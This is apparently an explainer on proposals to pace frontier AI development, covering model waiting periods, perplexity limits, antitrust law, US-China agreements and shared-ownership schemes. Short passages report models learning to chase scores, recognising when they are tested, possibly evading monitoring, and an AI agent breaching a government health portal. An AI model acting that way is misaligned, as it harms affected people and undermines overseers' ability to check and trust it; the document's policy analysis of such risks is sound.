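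Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in Chinese by IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. MacAskill's proposed limit of 10²⁷ operations for countries outside a joint project would therefore not have stopped any of those models. Amodei prefers capability thresholds for the law he has in mind.

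### A wait before each new model builds the next

Under Amodei's speed limit, a developer that had a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, so people could use the time to study the new model and fix its faults. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later ones more capable, Mynavi News reports.

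The wait limits how often AI can improve itself. If every model must wait 90 days before helping to build its successor, there can be at most about four generations a year, even if building them takes no time. The table shows the effect of this limit if each generation makes AI research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Research speed after that many generations |
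|---|---|---|
| 90 days | About 4 | 5 times the starting speed |
| 60 days | About 6 | 11 times |
| 14 days | About 26 | 38,000 times |

The last row shows that a two-week wait would do little to slow a very fast takeoff. Research could hardly accelerate 38,000-fold in practice, though, because experiments take time and the supply of chips is limited.

A waiting period doesn't limit the size of each step. With a 90-day wait, AI research could still become 38,000 times as fast in a year if each generation were 14 times as fast as the last. Developers would have a reason to aim for bigger steps, because each one would require a three-month wait. But Amodei's rule applies only to much more capable models, so a company might instead present one large advance as several small ones to avoid waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its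 wait.

Suppose AI would otherwise go through six generations in six weeks, one per week. Waiting 90 days between generations would stretch this to about 16 months, while waiting 14 days would stretch it to 16 weeks. If each generation took a year, a 90-day wait would add at most a quarter to that time, and probably less, because staff could keep working with the older model in the meantime. A long wait therefore adds relatively little time to a slow takeoff and could turn a fast one into something closer to a slow one, unless a single generation made the whole leap.

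Anthropic's trial is hard for outsiders to assess. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and capabilities work, and has not said that anyone will record which research used the new model. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Anthropic did tell investors about the delay in the prospectus it filed before its share listing, which is some evidence that the delay is real because a false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could in principle monitor both the training schedule and the research.

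### Perplexity as a yardstick

Thresholds need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI favours one called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Pachocki made the case on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it then predicts text that its developers kept out of training:

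Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the same for the second, and so on through all n tokens. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1, for a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

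OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis for the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). These small drops in loss came with enormous changes in ability, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

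Perplexity is attractive partly because developers can compare the loss of models several generations apart, whereas ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models improve. A limit on loss would also apply whether people or AI did the research behind a model. Pachocki worries that as soon as 2027 AI could make a flood of discoveries about pretraining, as it recently did in mathematics, and that work on alignment and monitoring would not keep up.

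He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One candidate is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He does not say what the limit should be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

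Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He nevertheless thinks that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. This can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses, which IT之家 reports as follows:

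| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The newsletter writer thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss might have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in that time.

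Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A company could leave most code out of pretraining, do badly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. Or it could comply honestly and put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Models with more pretraining have shown less misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests, where scores fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Limiting pretraining could therefore hold back the safer part of the process. Kaplan cautions that these scores are hard to interpret, because models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

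Pachocki had already acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without improving its perplexity, and that companies use different test data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their levels. A common limit would need a common test text, which someone would have to keep secret from every developer.

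Kaplan recommends several measures instead of a single limit on loss: benchmarks for fully trained models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. This combination would be harder to game but also harder to negotiate. Perplexity seems most useful as an early warning, since developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

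### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

If the companies agreed on a limit, they might break antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise to hold back better products resembles a promise to limit output, which courts usually condemn without considering its benefits. Customers who can prove that such an agreement harmed them can claim three times their losses.

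Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and the engineers could not substitute their own judgement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. That agreement delayed a technology that would protect the public, while AI companies would be delaying one they consider dangerous, but after the engineers' case the AI companies could not count on a court to accept that distinction.

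A company may still legally slow down by itself, and companies may lobby together for a law. The legal trouble starts when one company tells another that it will wait if the other does. Pachocki's suggestion that each developer adopt the common limits individually would be safer than a contract, but a court can infer an agreement from what companies say to each other and then do. Altman said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. That is true of precautions a company can take alone, but not necessarily of a joint speed limit, for which Amodei wants government support.

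The weakest support would be a statement from the Justice Department that it did not intend to sue. State attorneys general and private customers could still sue, and a later administration could reverse the decision. An exemption passed by Congress would be more secure. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a model, because it allows companies to make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But an American exemption would not protect companies from European Union law, which bans agreements that limit "technical development", with some exceptions.

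Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies obeying a law would not need to bargain with each other. This is a strong reason to prefer Amodei's legislation to a voluntary pact, but the legislation would be difficult to enact. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but Trump opposes pacing and could veto it. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted in favour.

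### Cartel and capture

Even a legal agreement might serve the companies more than the public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would decide how fast the technology advances. He says the rules for such an important technology cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

Whether a pact would hurt companies like Cohere depends on how it set the pace. A capability threshold would stop the leaders first, and followers could narrow the gap by improving their models up to the same threshold while the leaders worked on safeguards. If the pact instead allowed every company the same rate of improvement, followers could never catch up, and Gomez would have good reason to call it a cartel.

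The cost of compliance also favours large companies. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share offering, can easily afford government testing, an embedded evaluator and a wait of up to 90 days, while a smaller competitor would face the same overheads with a fraction of the money. Amodei would apply his law only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small firms, but a challenger would have to start paying these costs just as it began to threaten the leaders.

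In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a broader charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that he wants the government to impose practices Anthropic has already adopted, which would give Anthropic an advantage over competitors that have not. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, they would soon apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and says that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government puts them there.

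Amodei largely agrees on that last point. In his September essay, he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. In November he went further and proposed that government agencies be able to block the training, internal use or release of unsafe models. thezvi quotes him as saying that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule.

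Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better grounds for suspicion than Amodei's essays do. In October it was promoting a draft bill in Congress under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the text leaked, an Anthropic policy staffer said the company would revise that provision. Amodei's November principles are much stricter, but he has not published a bill to go with them, and the legislation Anthropic asks Congress to pass will show more clearly whether it wants to be restrained.

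Anthropic's conduct so far is mixed. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals were just a bid for regulatory capture. OpenAI has since paused some of its work, and Anthropic has delayed a training run by six weeks. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The delay did not change its product schedule and is a modest sacrifice, though more than most of its rivals have made.

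Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

The same concern limits how much time his own plan could gain. He writes that if companies in democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. He also wants a year or two for work on alignment. If the lead is only nine months, an agreement among American companies cannot provide that much time, even if they all keep to it.

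## An agreed pace between the United States and China

A pact among American companies would not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek, even if Congress made it law, so American developers could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, while Trump claims a lead of at least a year.

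The mtslive newsletter post *America First* discusses whether the United States could slow down without China. That depends on how much time safety work needs. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, a large American lead might provide most of that time. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. No American lead is nearly that long, so Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary, and criticises Amodei for hardly mentioning one in November.

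### Four agreements, from easiest to hardest

In his September essay, Amodei made coordination with China the last of his three steps and described four agreements the two governments might reach. The table lists them in his order of difficulty.

| Agreement | What each side would give up | What the other side would need to observe |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Very little that it admits to wanting | Whether models refuse to help, and what military laboratories do |
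| Testing of models before release | Some speed to market, and some secrecy about what its models can do | That the developer released the model it tested, and acted on the results |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Faster research, including military research | How much AI contributes to building its successor |
| A full pause | All progress at the frontier | That nobody is carrying out a large training run or the forbidden research |

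Both countries have already renounced biological weapons under a 1972 convention, so the ban would require them to give up little. But that convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes Amodei's hope that Trump and Xi would agree to the ban at their September summit, and objects that nobody could detect a violation in time. That objection is fair for secret state laboratories but weaker for commercial models, because either government could buy access to the other's models and try to get forbidden help from them. China might find this part of the ban harder to accept than it looks, because its developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

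Testing before release would be less of a change for China than for the United States. Chinese regulators had approved 11 models for public use by the autumn of 2023, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα θα πραγματοποιήσουν κυβερνητικές συνομιλίες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2023), a Greek news report based on the state agency Xinhua. Those reviews have been at least as much about political content as about catastrophic risk. Amodei suggests a global standards body that would test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both governments would find it much harder to let outsiders test their best models than to test those models on their own. Tests before release also miss any model that a developer uses only internally, and in a fast takeoff the most dangerous model might never be released.

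A speed limit would apply to those internal models, but someone would have to measure how fast they were advancing. Aditya Sinha, a columnist in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Nathan Lambert, an AI writer, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Chips and electricity are visible, but they only show how much computing a country does, not what the computing is for.

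The Associated Press reports that Amodei thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He is probably right about the United States. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind, and both countries then halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 18 months to cover it. An equal speed limit would double the American lead in time, whereas a capability threshold would let China catch up. The two governments could therefore agree on the need to slow down but disagree about which kind of limit to use.

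In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

Amodei includes a full pause as the hardest option, though he opposes one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research but leaves today's safe applications available. A pause would be politically harder to agree on than a speed limit, but it could be easier to check. Any large training run that inspectors found would violate a pause, whereas under a speed limit they would still have to work out whether it was too fast.

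### How far the missile comparison holds

Amodei compares his speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1972, after two and a half years of negotiation, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Amodei argues that the cap reduced the potential destruction while leaving each country able to deter the other.

Satellites could count launchers, and both governments promised not to hide them or interfere with each other's satellites. Sinha objects that no satellite can count a rate of self-improvement. Negotiators could instead limit something visible, such as chips, but that approach had problems under SALT too. The 1972 agreement capped launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile and added thousands of them during the decade. Under a cap on chips, developers could likewise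 use better algorithms to get more out of each chip.

Missiles also differ from AI in how much a small advantage matters. The agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based launchers against 1,054 American ones, and the United States could accept this because a fraction of its own forces would have been enough to destroy Soviet cities in return. If AI takeoff is slow, a rival that is somewhat behind might likewise still be able to defend itself. A fast takeoff could leave the follower without any comparable deterrent, in which case even a few months of cheating would matter.

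By the time of SALT, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear arms. China has not caught up in AI, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it is close enough to believe it can. If so, China has reason to delay any cap until it does.

Some Chinese officials and advisers may not find the precedent attractive. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a meeting in Beijing at which the American author mentioned nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow. A Chinese counterpart answered that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Arms control did not bring down the Soviet Union, but the remark suggests that when an American cites SALT, Chinese listeners may think China is being offered the losing side. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China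 framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci would keep the comparison but stress the danger that both countries shared. Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it authoritarian and a "grave danger".

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of accidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi decided in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI. A year later, in Lima, they agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) treats the Lima agreement as a modest starting point for broader cooperation.

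Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two further arrangements. According to the White House fact sheet, the countries will hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which will meet by November, and will set up a communication channel for incidents. China's Foreign Ministry announced the same two measures as part of an eight-point consensus. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details.

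The two accounts differ mainly over what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence". Neither government promised to limit what its developers build, and Trump said the day after the visit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

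The incident channel resembles the hotline between Washington and Moscow. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

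Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States could not warn China about an incident that an American company had not disclosed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A three-month delay would make the channel useless in a fast takeoff.

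It is unclear whether the Dialogue held its formal session in November. Early that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had begun the work by establishing the Dialogue, and that the two countries were setting up the warning channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a first step towards Amodei's second agreement, though it would not oblige anyone to adopt those practices.

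The known result of November came instead from the presidents, who met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This covers more than the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a major action, and neither country has an obvious way to check whether a person or a program made a decision in the other's armed forces. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks was more general.

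### China's proposals and its reply to Amodei

In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had said much the same in Washington. These statements would justify a ban on dangerous uses and perhaps shared testing, but Xi did not propose slowing development.

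China's broader proposals are about who takes part in governing AI. In October 2023 it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai and warned against letting a few countries and companies keep the technology to themselves. In September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. None of these proposals would require a Chinese developer to delay a model. They suit China because it is behind the United States in capability but has good relations with many governments that are further behind.

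Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party, responded much more harshly to Amodei's September essay. In a passage Alberto quotes, it accused him of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and of excluding it from global governance. Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi personally, though Xi's official statements have been much milder. The charge of exclusion is partly unfair, because Amodei does want an agreement with China. But he wants democratic countries to settle their standards first, so China might then face terms that others had already written.

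On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal is closer to what Beijing wants, but it is not binding. Four days earlier, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

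On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the declaration has no deadlines or common risk limits. Since each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate, the alerts are the more definite commitment. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so most of the world's frontier development is covered only in part or not at all.

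### Asking a rival to slow while restricting its chips

In the November essay, Amodei calls for the United States to seek to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He would deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and protect American models against theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. To Beijing, this looks like the United States asking China to slow down voluntarily while already trying to make it do so. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

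Amodei argues that a secure lead would give American companies room to slow down. If export controls increased the American lead from nine to 18 months, these companies could spend twice as long on safety without needing China's agreement. This is a good argument for having controls in case diplomacy fails. But it depends on American developers using the extra time to slow down, and the White House has said it does not intend for that to happen.

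A large lead could also provoke the rival. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could also end the American lead. The danger is greatest if both governments expect a fast takeoff, because the one behind would then think it had only one chance to act.

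Sinha makes a related criticism using a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model describes a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, and inspections could help. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it, so better inspections would mostly confirm that the laggard was cheating.

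In Sinha's reading, Amodei's plan is meant for Subversion and uses chip controls to stop the sprint. But in the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not change that view. Sinha counts three paragraphs about chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. The model leaves out a lot because it has only two players and four quantities, and chip controls might still provide time for China's leaders to change their minds. Still, the result suggests that it would be worth giving China detailed evidence about events such as the attack on Hugging Face, even if China gave nothing in return.

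The controls would be more useful in a negotiation if China knew what would get them lifted. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced chips to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue, and that by December it had approved Nvidia's more powerful H200. The administration accepted money for chip access that it could have traded for limits on AI development.

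Remote access might be the best concession to offer. The United States cannot take back a chip once China has bought it, but an American company that rents out computing power can see roughly how much a customer uses and can cut the customer off the same day. Washington could offer more rented computing power in stages as China accepted inspections. The November rule moves in the opposite direction. China may also not want to depend on computing power that the United States can cut off, especially while it is building up its own chip industry.

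### What could be ready in months

A declaration against using AI to make biological weapons could be ready soonest. The Lima agreement was one sentence long, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments could also begin comparing test methods within months. A common body with access to both countries' unreleased models would probably take years, because the governments would have to agree on its staff, its powers and how it would keep secrets.

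The speed limit is further off. The SALT negotiations took two and a half years even though the satellites that would check compliance were already in orbit, and nobody has yet built the equivalent for AI research. A verified pause would need much of the same verification equipment. Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. This first pause could start as soon as Washington chose, but without a deal it could last only as long as the American lead.

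A frightening accident might speed up agreement. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline within eight months but took almost ten years to agree to limit their missiles. If a fast takeoff began in 2027, the incident channel would probably be the only one of these arrangements working, provided the two governments had already decided what to use it for.

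## Shared ownership and benefits, with development left to companies

Under shared ownership, the companies keep developing AI separately and nobody has to agree on a pace, but each rival has a stake in the others' success. A government that owned a tenth of every frontier developer, for example, would profit whichever of them succeeded, so it would have less reason to rush a project of its own. Under benefit sharing, developers or their host governments promise to pass on part of the gains to people who own no shares in the companies.

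### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this approach, in which one or more companies develop AGI and individuals, pension funds and governments around the world buy their shares. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", since stock markets already list several AI developers and many of their suppliers. He is not strongly convinced of the approach, but wanted a detailed version to compare with the alternatives.

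His first change would let foreign governments, including America's rivals, own shares, up to perhaps 20 per cent per country. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, which would carry one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, so a country could gain influence over the company by accepting safety rules.

Foreign investors would also have to believe that the United States would not take the company once it became valuable. American leaders would promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could keep some intellectual property and data centres abroad. Bostrom also suggests data centres that run only while enough foreign governments keep sending them a coded signal. If nine governments had keys and the data centres needed four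 signals, at least six governments would have to stop signalling to shut them down.

The company's board would meet more often than usual and have its own means of checking on management. Charities with a mission to benefit everyone would ideally hold a large block of shares. The host government would write the safety rules and could halt work on stronger models until the company complied. Governments could add arms control treaties or non-aggression pacts later, but this arrangement does not depend on them.

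Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. Several would probably keep racing, because selling shares to foreigners does not oblige a company to slow down. A single company could pause more easily, which is why MacAskill, in his plan for Forethought, wants a monopoly. But the United States would have to merge the company's competitors into it or suppress them, and that would concentrate power much as a joint project would.

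### Using institutions that already exist

| Model | Who owns the project | Who pays | Main drawback, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Its taxpayers | Excludes the rest of the world and concentrates power |
| CERN | Several governments | Their taxpayers | Slow to set up, and international staff make secrets hard to keep |
| Intelsat | Member states, according to investment and use | Mostly the member states | Needs a new treaty and a lot of public money |
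| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys shares | Mostly private investors | Rival states might still build their own AI |

Bostrom thinks his model suits short timelines because it uses institutions that already exist. If AGI is only a few years away, governments may not have time to negotiate a treaty, raise the money and recruit staff, but company law, stock exchanges and property courts are already working. Anthropic's shares were trading by 19 November 2026, less than six months after it sent regulators a confidential draft of its share prospectus on 1 June. Intelsat's members, by contrast, took nine years to replace their temporary agreement with a permanent one.

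Some countries might still prefer an international organisation like Intelsat. The United States would tax an American company's profits, whereas a treaty could exempt an international organisation. A partnership between governments might also seem a more legitimate developer of superintelligence than a foreign corporation.

Bostrom defends the fairness of his model by comparing it with a purely American project. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, ownership of the world's shares scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8 per cent of the world's people would have none. An American project is therefore a low standard for fairness. People too poor to buy shares would get little under either model unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

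### What a 30 per cent stake changes

Suppose two companies, A and B, are racing, and the winner will be worth $100 billion and the loser nothing. A's owners gain $100 billion by winning. If they also own 30 per cent of B, they get $30 billion even when A loses, so beating B is worth only $70 billion to them. If the owners of the two companies swap 30 per cent of their shares, A's owners get $70 billion when A wins and $30 billion when B wins, and the gain from winning falls to $40 billion.

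A smaller gain makes risks less attractive. Suppose each company has an even chance of winning if A tests its model properly. If A skips the tests, there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident that makes both companies worthless, but if there is no accident, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The table shows the average result for A's owners, excluding what they paid for any stake in B.

| Ownership | A tests its model | A skips the tests |
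|---|---|---|
| No stake in B | $50 billion | $54 billion |
| A's owners also hold 30 per cent of B | $65 billion | $64.8 billion |
| The owners swap 30 per cent | $50 billion | $48.6 billion |

Without a stake, skipping the tests pays. With one, testing is slightly better, and after a swap it is clearly better.

This works only if the prize is mainly money. Winning might also give A's owners power over other people, such as control of new weapons. If they valued that power at more than $35 billion, they would again gain from skipping the tests, because swapping shares divides the profits but not the power. Profit may be most of the prize for two companies, but it probably is not for the United States and China. Bostrom accepts that shares alone would not persuade a rival power to give up its own AI, but he hopes they might make its project a little smaller or less urgent.

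The managers who decide whether to test may also have different interests from the owners. An index fund with equal holdings in A and B gains nothing when one beats the other, but A's managers decide when A releases a model, and most of their wealth may be in A.

Some AI developers already own stakes in their rivals. Google, which develops the Gemini models, agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic stock in November 2026, on top of earlier investments. Bercea reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic has also committed at least $121.3 billion to computing capacity from Google. Amazon, which also builds its own models, holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic. Both companies would profit from Anthropic's success but still compete with it. A company that profits from its rival's sales has less reason to take risks, but also less reason to cut its prices. Much larger stakes could conflict with American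 antitrust law, which prohibits share purchases that may substantially lessen competition.

### The Windfall Clause

A company can share its gains without selling any shares. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The donation depends on the company's annual profit as a share of world output, and works like an income tax:

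| Profit as a share of world output | Donation from the profit within that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent on the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion), and 20 per cent on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit.

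O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors can promise this much without betraying their shareholders, because American courts judge a commitment by its expected cost when the company makes it. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of such profits, they put that cost at about $650 million in total, around 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. But the argument weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. If the chance rose to 20 per cent, the expected cost would be about $13 billion. A company that waits to sign until it expects superintelligence within a few years will therefore find the commitment harder to justify.

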